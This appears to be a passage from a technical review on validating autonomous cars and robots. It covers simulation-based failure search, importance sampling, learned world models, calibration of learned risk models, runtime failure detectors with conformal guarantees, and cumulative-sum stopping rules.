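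When a test can only return pass or fail, Moss and colleagues put the Gaussian process's output through an S-shaped function, which converts it to a probability of failure. They tried this on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. A flight simulator produced images for descent angles of 1 to 7 degrees and distances of up to 4 nautical miles, including approaches that would be dangerous to fly. The program divided its runs between conditions where its predictions were uncertain, conditions near the estimated boundary of the failure region, and conditions where failure was likely. The network failed to find the runway in 571 of 999 runs. After weighting each condition by how often aircraft would fly it, they estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, which would mean about six failures in 999 ordinary approaches.

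Dividing the runs in this way matters when failures occur in more than one region. Two methods were each given 90 runs on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. The error in the estimated failure probability was 94% for a program that only refined the boundary and 4% for the combined method.

### How many dimensions it can handle

The runway map has only two dimensions. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) uses up to six to test software that plans a car's path along a straight two-lane road. The first experiment varied the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. A full grid of 1,331 runs showed two kinds of failure. The car left the road in 56 runs, and the software could not find a path in 52. A Gaussian-process search that balanced exploring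 new regions against revisiting known bad ones found an example of each kind in fewer than 100 runs on average. A greedier version, which stayed close to the worst result so far, missed one kind in 5 of 10 trials.

The researchers then added wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane, which raised the full grid to 19,800 runs. They report that the search needed about a hundredth as many. But failures were common, with the car leaving the road in 31% of the grid runs and the software finding no path in 3.6%. Picking grid conditions at random would find one failure of each kind in about 28 runs on average, so comparing the search with the full grid overstates its efficiency. One trial took 472 runs to find the rarer kind. The search also stopped at the first example of each kind, so it did not map the full range of dangerous conditions.

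A map becomes harder to draw with each added attribute because the boundary gets bigger. If engineers divide every attribute into ten steps, the boundary passes through roughly 10 cells with two attributes, 100,000 with six and 10¹⁹ with 20. Mapping a smooth boundary takes far fewer runs than there are cells, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs take a million times as long to process. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) names this cubic growth as the method's main disadvantage.

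An ordinary Gaussian process can search for a single worst condition in up to about 20 dimensions, though this is a common rule of thumb rather than a sharp cut-off. Mapping a whole boundary probably becomes impractical well below 20, and the driving results cover no more than six. To handle more dimensions, engineers have to leave out attributes that matter little or assume that most attributes act independently.

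### Searching for a worker's mistakes

A Gaussian process also needs a sensible distance between conditions, which is hard to define for sequences of human actions. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, searched for dangerous sequences directly. In their simulated workplace, a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away. The worker performs six actions per cycle, each of which can be walking, picking up, waiting or putting down, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Ruling out impossible ones, such as putting down a part before picking it up, left 266. The worker's walking speed and the part's position on the table could also vary.

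The program first ran the sequences closest to the correct one and gave each a risk score. It then varied the speed and position in the highest-scoring sequences to make them riskier. The researchers had built safety flaws into the workplace for the program to find. With 500 runs, it found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for the random search. A variant that also used runs on low-scoring sequences did worse than the random search at both run counts. Whether guidance helped therefore depended on the number of runs and the details of the search.

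Huck and colleagues did not run every possibility, so nobody knows how many of the 266 sequences were hazardous. Their result also doesn't account for how often workers make these mistakes. The hazardous sequences that the guided search found in 500 runs were, on average, about three errors away from the correct sequence. A hazard that requires three errors in one six-step cycle may matter much less than a hazard that requires only one.

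### Making rare failures common

Engineers can estimate a failure probability from simulations only if they account for how often each condition occurs. The direct way is to sample conditions as often as they occur in real use and count the failures. If the failure probability is P, the relative error after n runs is about 1 ÷ √(nP). Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 10⁸ runs.

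Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the natural probability of condition x and q(x) the probability with which the program proposes it. The estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. If the program proposes a condition 1,000 times as often as it occurs, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. Testing extra closed lanes and multiplying the failure rate by 0.1%, as in the earlier robotaxi example, is a simple case of the same idea.

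In the ideal case, every failure has the same weight. If the program causes a failure in one run out of ten and the true probability is one in a million, each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The relative error after n runs is then √(0.9 ÷ (0.1n)), which falls to 10% after 900 runs. Those runs would contain about 90 failures, giving an estimate of 90 ÷ 900 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

### Failures the program never proposes

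Suppose a car's crash probability is one in a million, with 0.6 in a million from other cars cutting in and 0.4 in a million from pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans. If the program never generates the pedestrian cases, its estimate will settle at 0.6 in a million. More runs will shrink the error bar around this wrong estimate, and nothing in the results will show that a kind of crash is missing.

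Proposing the pedestrian crash very rarely is hardly better. If it comes up once in ten million runs, the estimate is correct on average, but 900 runs will almost certainly not include it. If they do, the crash has a weight of 4 and raises the estimate to about 0.4%, more than 4,000 times the true value. Engineers often mix in some runs at natural frequencies so that every crash the simulator can produce is possible. But if a tenth of the runs are natural, they will produce the pedestrian crash only about once in 25 million total runs.

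Importance sampling can miss a failure region even in small test problems. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with three failure regions, in which an existing method misses the third and produces a biased estimate. A version that more often proposes distant conditions finds the third region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) compared its own method with two others and found that the bias of the other two tended to grow as failures became rarer, which is when engineers most need importance sampling.

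*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several samplers that push each other apart, so they do not all crowd into the same failure region. The method gave accurate estimates on its test problems without knowing in advance how many regions there were or where they lay. The researchers could check for missed failures because they had set the problems themselves, but a company testing a car cannot check this way.

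### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In driving, the dangerous condition is often a sequence of moves by several other cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make those moves. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. This method normally works badly for finding crashes because almost every moment in traffic is harmless, and the network learns nothing from those moments. The researchers discarded them, which cut 99.3% of the time steps in one comparison.

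Most of the time, the surrounding cars drive like people in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something hostile, such as cutting in. The program divides the probability that a human driver would have made that move by the probability that the network would choose it. The product of these ratios over a whole trip is the importance sampling weight, p/q.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in about 1.6 out of 10 million ordinary 400 m trips. In the trained traffic it crashed in 3.2 out of 1,000, about 20,000 times as often. The number of trips needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% fell by a factor of only about 2,100, from 190 million to an average of 91,000, because the crashes had very unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 trips would have been enough.

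The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, and calculated that with ordinary traffic they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each.

Feng and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary simulated traffic, so the agreement shows that the weighting works, but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. In one version of the training, the network learned only from its own current choice of moves, and the resulting crash rate was too low. The simulation covers road layout and moving vehicles, two of the six layers engineers commonly use to describe a driving scenario, but leaves out weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. The researchers suggest adding weather by collecting large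 amounts of driving data, but such data are scarce for conditions outside the ODD.

### Learned simulators

A conventional simulator calculates movement from equations and draws scenery that people have modelled. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what the sensors will record next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes this as a probability:

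p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ, c)

Here o is what the sensors record at each moment, a is the car's action, and c is any extra setting, such as the weather. Because the prediction depends on the car's actions, engineers can let the driving software steer through the generated scene.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the model generates matching camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a fire, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. The company presents the model as a way to explore situations its fleet has never observed, which risk modelling outside the ODD requires.

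The announcement includes no measurements of how accurate these scenes are. A simulated flood can look convincing even if the water slows the car too little or reflects laser light incorrectly. Simulating a condition also does not ensure that the car can handle it. Waymo published its flood scene in February 2026, two months before the flood incident that led to its recall.

Robot developers use learned simulators too. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics team tests its control software in a simulator based on Veo, a video-generating model. Realistic video is weak evidence that such a test is valid. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of how close world models are to true simulators, lists a benchmark called World-in-World whose main finding is that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

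*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison study, provides the clearest evidence of how learned simulators fail. It tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam videos that ended in a collision. Each model received a single frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car went on to take. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other cases, the car most often slowed or stopped instead of following the path it was given. Sometimes the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van in the car's path faded away.

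The researchers attribute this to the training data. Ordinary driving recordings contain almost no collisions, so the dangerous situations in them nearly always end safely. A new model trained on a roughly even mixture of ordinary driving and dashcam footage from an accident collection generated the collision in 86% of the same cases. The test videos came from that collection too, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with this kind of footage. But the new model generated a collision in only 8% of harmless clips from the collection, so it was not simply predicting a crash for all footage in that style.

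The new model's better predictions also led to better choices about when to brake. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and used each model to compare braking with driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the comparison favoured braking at all 30 decision points with the new model and at 9 of them with Vista. With the new model, it also favoured braking too early at 3 of the 30 earlier points, when the dummy had not yet moved. The decision points came from only six trials, and the van was moving slowly.

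Even the new model could not give a crash probability directly. Real cars crash in far fewer than 1% of such short clips, so if a simulator adds a false collision to 8% of harmless clips, or even 1%, the false collisions would far outnumber the real ones.

### The gap between simulation and reality

The most direct way to measure a simulator's error is to compare its results with those from a track under the same conditions. Unjhawala and colleagues did this with NASA's rover on a soil ramp. Moss and colleagues suggest a similar check for their runway detector, in which pilots would fly some of the simulated approaches that are safe. That would test the simulator where it is probably most accurate and leave the dangerous approaches unchecked.

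A simulator can agree well with reality inside the limits and still be badly wrong outside them. Suppose the simulated car in the fog example brakes at 6 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the real car needs 1.7 m more road than the simulation predicts, which engineers might dismiss as measurement error. At 30 m/s it needs 15 m more, which raises the minimum visibility for stopping in time from 90 m to 105 m. The map from the earlier example would therefore be too optimistic at high speed.

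Engineers could correct the braking rate after a few track tests at high speed. Errors are harder to find in a condition nobody can stage, such as a tornado, or one nobody thought to include. Road data also help correct a simulator mainly in the conditions where cars often drive, which are inside the ODD. Standard measures of video quality, for example, did not reveal that crashes were missing from Vista's and GEM's videos, because they compare the look and movement of generated videos with real ones and do not check whether a particular encounter ends in a crash.

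Searching for failures can make a simulator's errors more prominent. If a fault in the tyre model makes cars spin at one speed, a program looking for failures will tend to find that speed and keep returning to it. Engineers can catch such a false failure by repeating the run on a track. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous. Huck and colleagues warn that a hazard may never appear in the simulation, in which case no search will find it. Their simulated worker, for example, could not stray from the planned walking path.

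Accident videos and crash dummies provide some of the missing real data from outside the limits, but not all of it. The videos come from dashcams, so they contain no lidar readings, and human drivers' crashes may differ from an automated car's.

An error bar from importance sampling reflects only the number of runs, so it does not include errors in the simulator. If a simulator reproduced 9% of the crashes that would really happen, as Vista did half a second before impact, the estimated crash probability would be about 11 times too low, even if there were enough runs to reduce the error bar to 10%.

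## Checking a learned risk model

A risk model built from near misses, simulation or recorded failures will return a number for almost any condition, including conditions unlike any in its data. Before relying on that number, an engineer can check whether the model's probabilities match observed frequencies and what it predicts for conditions far from its data. The engineer can also check whether the predicted risk rises with danger or only with unfamiliar conditions, and whether any guarantee that comes with the model still holds outside the robot's rated limits.

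### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank risks correctly and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. Suppose a model sorts a delivery robot's trips into three groups of 10,000 and predicts failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The robot should then have 10, 100 and 1,000 failures, but it has 30, 300 and 3,000. The model has put the groups in the right order but understated every risk threefold.

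Researchers often report only how well a model ranks trips by risk, using a measure called ROC-AUC. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50%. Tripling every probability leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so a model can rank trips well even when its probabilities are wrong. Conversely, a model that gave all 30,000 trips the true average risk of 11.1% would predict the right total number of failures but have a ROC-AUC of 50%.

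Ranking is enough to decide which condition to test next, or to pick the ten robots that a supervisor with ten screens should watch. An engineer needs true probabilities to compare a risk with a fixed limit, weigh it against the danger of stopping, or add up the failures a fleet should expect. A company that accepts a risk of 0.2% per trip would approve the lowest group because its predicted risk is 0.1%, although its real risk is 0.3%. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends judging models that give grades by how well they rank cases, models that give probabilities by their calibration, and models that monitor a robot as it works by the timing of their alarms.

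In the lowest group, 30 failures in 10,000 trips put the true risk between 0.20% and 0.43%, at 95% confidence, so the predicted 0.1% is clearly too low. With only 1,000 trips, the model would predict one failure and the robot might have three. Even if the model were right, three or more failures would happen 8% of the time.

A model can also predict the total number of failures correctly but be wrong about the risk outside the limits. Suppose it predicts 10 failures in 10,000 trips inside the limits and 1 in 100 trips outside them, and the robot fails 6 times inside and 5 times outside. The total is 11, as predicted, but the model has understated the risk outside the limits by a factor of five. Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for each range of exceedance, although they will have the fewest trips in the ranges where they most need data. Multiplying every estimate by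 a correction factor works only if the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere, which engineers cannot establish from trips inside the limits.

### Far from the data

The Gaussian process that mapped the car's stopping distance in fog started from a prior mean, the value it assumes before seeing any tests. With a prior mean m, its estimate is

μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

Far from every test, the covariances in k shrink to zero and the estimate returns to m. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) gives the same limit and adds that the variance returns to its prior value. The model's uncertainty therefore stops growing at some distance from the data.

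Suppose the car usually stops with 40 m to spare, so the engineers set m to 40 m, with a standard deviation of 20 m and a length scale of 5 m/s. They run one test at 20 m/s with 53 m of visibility, and the car stops with 10 m left. At higher speeds in the same fog, the model gives:

| Speed | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Estimated chance of not stopping in time | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
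| 20 m/s | 10 m | 0 m | 0% | 10 m |
| 25 m/s | 22 m | 16 m | 8.5% | −11 m |
| 30 m/s | 36 m | 20 m | 3.5% | −37 m |
| 35 m/s | 40 m | 20 m | 2.4% | −66 m |

Above 25 m/s, the estimated risk falls as the car goes faster, although the car would hit the obstacle at all three higher speeds. This decrease comes entirely from the prior mean.

Kimpton, Challenor and Williamson describe the same problem in *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs* (2020). Their Gaussian process uses the sign of a hidden function to divide conditions into two classes, such as those in which a program runs and those in which it fails. If the prior mean is a constant near zero, the function drifts back towards zero at the edges of the map and can easily change sign there. They suggest a sloping prior mean when a single boundary separates the classes, and a curved one when one class lies on both sides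 of the other. For the car, the engineers could use the stopping-distance formula as the prior mean, so the model only has to learn how the real car differs from the formula.

A decision tree splits the data into regions and predicts one value in each, so beyond the range of its training data it repeats the value at the edge. A random forest averages many such trees, so it does the same. In simulated tests well beyond the training range, *Progression* (2024) found that a random forest did worst of four methods in every scenario.

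Outside the range of their training data, neural networks tend to continue in straight lines. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for simple networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Many newer networks use a smoother unit called GELU. Although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a test in which a whole GELU network diverged on both.

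The choice of model can matter more than the data. Suppose engineers have tested an arm's joints up to 1.2 times their rating, where 0.5% fail, and the true curve is the log-normal one from the earlier overload example. Models that agree closely up to that point could give very different risks at twice the rating:

| How the model continues past 1.2 times the rating | Estimated probability of failure at twice the rating |
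|---|---|
| Flat, like a decision tree | 0.5% |
| Straight line in the probability | 6% |
| Straight line in the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | 99% |
| True curve | 50% |

Classification networks usually compute log-odds, so if these continue in a straight line outside the training data, the predicted probabilities soon get close to 0 or 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. The network in the table predicts failure with high confidence, which errs on the side of caution. If the log-odds of failure had been falling at the edge of the data, it would have predicted safety with just as much confidence.

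A cautious default treats a condition as dangerous until there is evidence that it is safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), on robots exploring unknown surroundings, counts a state as safe only if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ limit

where μ is the estimated danger, σ its standard deviation and β the degree of caution. For the car, the equivalent rule is that the estimated gap minus β standard deviations must be at least zero. With β at 1.96, this rejects 25 and 30 m/s but accepts 35 m/s, where the lower bound is half a metre. Caution about uncertainty therefore cannot make up for an optimistic prior. With a prior mean of zero, the lower bound far from any test would be −39 m, and the rule would reject every unknown condition.

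*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses such a rule to tune robots. The program starts from settings that engineers know to be safe and tries a new one only if its whole confidence interval is on the safe side of the limit. Each successful trial lets the program try settings a little further from the ones it started with.

Using the pessimistic end of the interval slows progress, especially with many attributes, and the program may never reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) therefore proposes using the optimistic end instead, but allows this only when the required probability of safety is below one half. Such a low requirement may suit a simulated robot, but not one working near people.

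### Novelty and danger

A model that outputs high uncertainty in unfamiliar conditions passes the previous check. However, unfamiliar conditions can be harmless, as with the empty, motionless arm, and familiar conditions can be dangerous, as on the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect novelty detector would miss. They gave two networks a mix of familiar test images and unfamiliar ones from 27 sources, and simulated a detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images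 were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered.

The perfect detector also discarded correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the images at that level would lose four correct answers for every wrong one.

The share of a network's errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. A perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors if half the images are unfamiliar, but only 14% if one in 100 is, which is closer to ordinary driving.

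*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from robots. It studied policies, here meaning neural networks trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object, while physical robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. The researchers changed conditions such as block size or chair position, and the policies sometimes coped and sometimes failed. One existing novelty detector, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster of past observations, cleared only 24% of the successful runs and flagged the rest.

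FIPER sounds an alarm only when two scores are both high. The first is the error of a network trained on successful runs to copy the outputs of a random network, and this error rises when the robot sees something new. The second measures how scattered the robot's possible next movements are when many are sampled from the policy. FIPER caught 91% of failures and correctly passed 65% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but passed only 5% of successful runs. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a different second filter, a vision-language model that discards deviations it classifies as harmless.

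One study of simulated driving gives more favourable evidence. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, detected most misbehaviours with no false alarms. An ensemble gives a warning when its networks choose different actions, which may be more closely related to danger than how unusual an image is. But networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and then the ensemble gives no warning.

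### What a conformal guarantee covers

Every detector needs a threshold for its alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to set one with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the detector, then fix it.
2. Collect n successful runs that played no part in the training, and record the highest score in each.
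3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the kth as the threshold.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs for each task and sets α at 5%, so k is 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it ranks highest and causes a false alarm one time in 20.

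With ten runs, k would be 11, but there is no 11th score, so ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. Römer and colleagues had only ten runs for each physical task. FIPER's best results also came from a threshold that varies over time in a way their guarantee does not cover. In those results, averaged over target rates of 1% to 10%, FIPER raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, some of which took place in altered conditions.

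Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

More importantly for safety, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it. Engineers can limit missed failures instead by calibrating on failures, but they first have to collect examples. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on runs in which a robot spilled something, which limits the chance of accepting a movement that causes a spill.

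### When the robot leaves the calibrated conditions

The argument about 20 equally likely places requires the new run and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when a robot leaves its envelope. If all 19 calibration lifts were under 10 kg and the next is 18 kg, we can't treat the new lift as another draw from the same set.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons the guarantee may not hold in service. The first three closely match the ways a robot can leave its rated envelope. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that updating a robot's own control policy can also invalidate the guarantee.

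If successful runs have normally distributed scores and the detector's threshold gives 5% false alarms, an overload that raises those scores by one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate to 26%. A rise of two standard deviations increases it to 64%. If a change lowers the scores of failing runs, the detector misses more failures, but the false-alarm rate does not reflect this.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports this on physical robots. Its detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. The detector's best score comes from a network that converts familiar observations into ordinary random noise, so an observation that turns into unusually large noise is probably new.

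They tested it on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg and handing a hammer from one arm to the other. They also tested it on two real Franka arms, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The best score for each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat flattering because they picked the best score afterwards.

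In simulation, thresholds set using ordinary runs still worked after Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm. On the real arms, they either crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. Most detectors did worse in these tests with thresholds set using ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure. The researchers point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

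Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped. This is the simplest fix, but it requires operating the robot in that setting before a reliable alarm exists.

A second repair assumes a limit on how much conditions can change. The change is measured by the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for a different application, that the guarantee weakens by at most ρ. With α at 5% and ρ at 10%, up to 15% of successful runs could cause false alarms. If every old lift was under 10 kg and every new one is over 10 kg, the old and new conditions don't overlap, so ρ is 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee.

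*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a related correction that widens the margins to allow for a limited change. For an alarm, this means raising the threshold, which restores the false-alarm rate but misses more failures. Both methods require knowing the size of the change in advance.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, instead use new cases without recorded outcomes to estimate how much of the guarantee has been lost. This avoids guessing how much conditions have changed, but the robot must already have met the new conditions often enough to provide those cases.

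### Do failure detectors work on new tasks?

A detector can also learn from failures. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, general-purpose policies that turn images and written instructions into movements. Such models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they trained on but only 30–60% of new ones. SAFE trains on a model's internal signals from both successful and failed runs, then uses those signals to score how likely the current run is to fail.

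On new tasks, the better version of SAFE had an average ROC-AUC of 78% across four combinations of model and simulated test, compared with 74% for the best alternative. A novelty detector like the first half of FIPER averaged 66%, even though the researchers had adapted it to learn from failures too. For one model it scored 47%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also ran 13 tasks on a physical Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and held out three tasks to test the detector. SAFE again did best. The researchers set its alarm thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones, so the conformal guarantee did not strictly apply to those tests.

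Internal signals may reveal trouble before it shows in the scene. But *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that engineers must refit the detector for every new policy. SAFE's score is also not a probability. One version adds up its outputs over the run, so the total can exceed 1.

A more basic problem affects many of these results. A successful run usually ends when the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until a time limit. A detector can therefore score well just by waiting. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested this by replacing the detector with a clock that has no sensors and sounds an alarm when a run has gone on too long. On FIPER's five tasks, the clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four:

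| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER among runs still going at a quarter of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing the T | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Folding the rope | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing the chair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The last column is a fairer test because every run in it has lasted equally long, so the clock can do no better than chance. FIPER does better than chance on some tasks, but much less well than its overall scores suggest. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock is never significantly better than FIPER and is clearly worse on two tasks.

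To confirm the cause, Li, Fan and colleagues recorded 816 new runs with another policy, GR00T N1.7. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. In a separate test of 1,248 runs, adding camera images to data on the robot's position and movements improved ROC-AUC by 0.35 percentage points. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain below 2 points would be too small to matter in practice.

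*SAFE* reduces the problem by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. Elapsed time alone still reaches a ROC-AUC of 59% when the tasks are pooled, because tasks differ in length and difficulty.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they happen and does not predict them, so its alarm may come too late to prevent an accident such as a dropped hammer. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to give earlier warning by predicting the result of the robot's next movement and estimating the risk in that predicted state. Most failures in all these tests were unfinished tasks, such as a towel left unfolded, so a good detection rate is not yet evidence about injuries.

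### Tying uncertainty to the causes of risk

Most of these detectors learn which signals go with failure but not why. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose starting from the causes of failure. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

Engineers first list the hazards and break each one down in a fault tree, a diagram of the events that lead to it. A collision might require a pedestrian behind a parked car and a detector that misses them. They link each event to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting, road surface and speed, and these become attributes of the ODD. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, whose probabilities come first from experts and later from simulation or service data.

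The network also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thorough the testing was, and how much the detector's outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off. As the car drives, it feeds the current weather, lighting and speed into the network, which returns an updated confidence that the detector is working correctly. If rain starts, that confidence can fall even when the camera images look familiar to the detector. The network can therefore account for dangerous conditions that a novelty detector misses because they look familiar, but only if somebody listed the cause.

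The probabilities still need checking. The initial network multiplies the probabilities of events that must occur together, which is correct only if the events are independent. If a pedestrian is hidden 10% of the time and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians, multiplying gives a 1% chance that a pedestrian is both hidden and missed. If the detector misses half of the hidden pedestrians, the true chance is 5%. Engineers can correct this in the network's tables, but only if they know about the dependence.

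The method can also refine the ODD's boundaries by fitting a decision tree to simulated runs. For fast driving in very heavy rain, two of the published rules put the car inside its ODD when visibility is at most 2,615 m and outside it when visibility is better, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Too few simulated runs in those conditions could produce such rules, and a reviewer who knew the causes would catch the error.

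Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, by changing the weather and displaying the confidence score as the car drove. They did not report how often the detector worked at high or low scores, so nobody can yet say whether a confidence of 90% means the detector works nine times in ten.

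## Deciding when to stop, slow down or carry on

A risk model only estimates how likely a robot is to fail, so the robot also needs a rule for turning that estimate into an action. Gupta and colleagues outline a rule in which their monitor, which tracks how long and how often a robot stays in a risky state, would trigger an emergency stop when the total passes a cut-off that engineers have set or learned from data. The main advantage they see is that people can understand why the robot stopped. They give no formula for the rule and did not test it.

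### Adding up time and count

One way to write the rule is as a leaking total. Every second, the monitor keeps 95% of the old total A and adds the current risk score r:

A ← 0.95A + r

For the car at the redline, let r be 1 at the redline and 0 below it, with a cut-off of 10. Holding the engine at the redline triggers the alarm after 14 seconds. A single 5-second burst while overtaking raises the total to 4.5, which then halves about every 14 seconds. If the driver repeats the burst with 5-second rests, the fifth burst triggers the alarm, but with 10-second rests the total never reaches the cut-off. The leak suits a motor that cools between overloads, but a total that represents permanent wear should not leak.

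A cumulative-sum test works better when the readings are noisy:

S ← max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the latest reading and k is an allowance set between the normal level and the dangerous one. The alarm sounds when S passes a cut-off h. Suppose a sensor gives one reading a second with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in normal work and 1 during an overload. With k at 0.5, a standard approximation gives:

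| Cut-off h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 minutes | 8 s |
| 8 | 5 hours | 16 s |
| 12 | 12 days | 24 s |

Each extra 8 seconds of delay makes false alarms about 55 times rarer. An alarm based only on single readings, set to give one false alarm every 5 hours, would take more than 8 minutes on average to detect the same overload. Adding up readings is therefore a good way to detect a small, lasting overload. For a sudden large one, engineers also need a fixed limit that stops the robot at once. These figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent from one second to the next. If bad readings tend to follow each other, false alarms will be more common.

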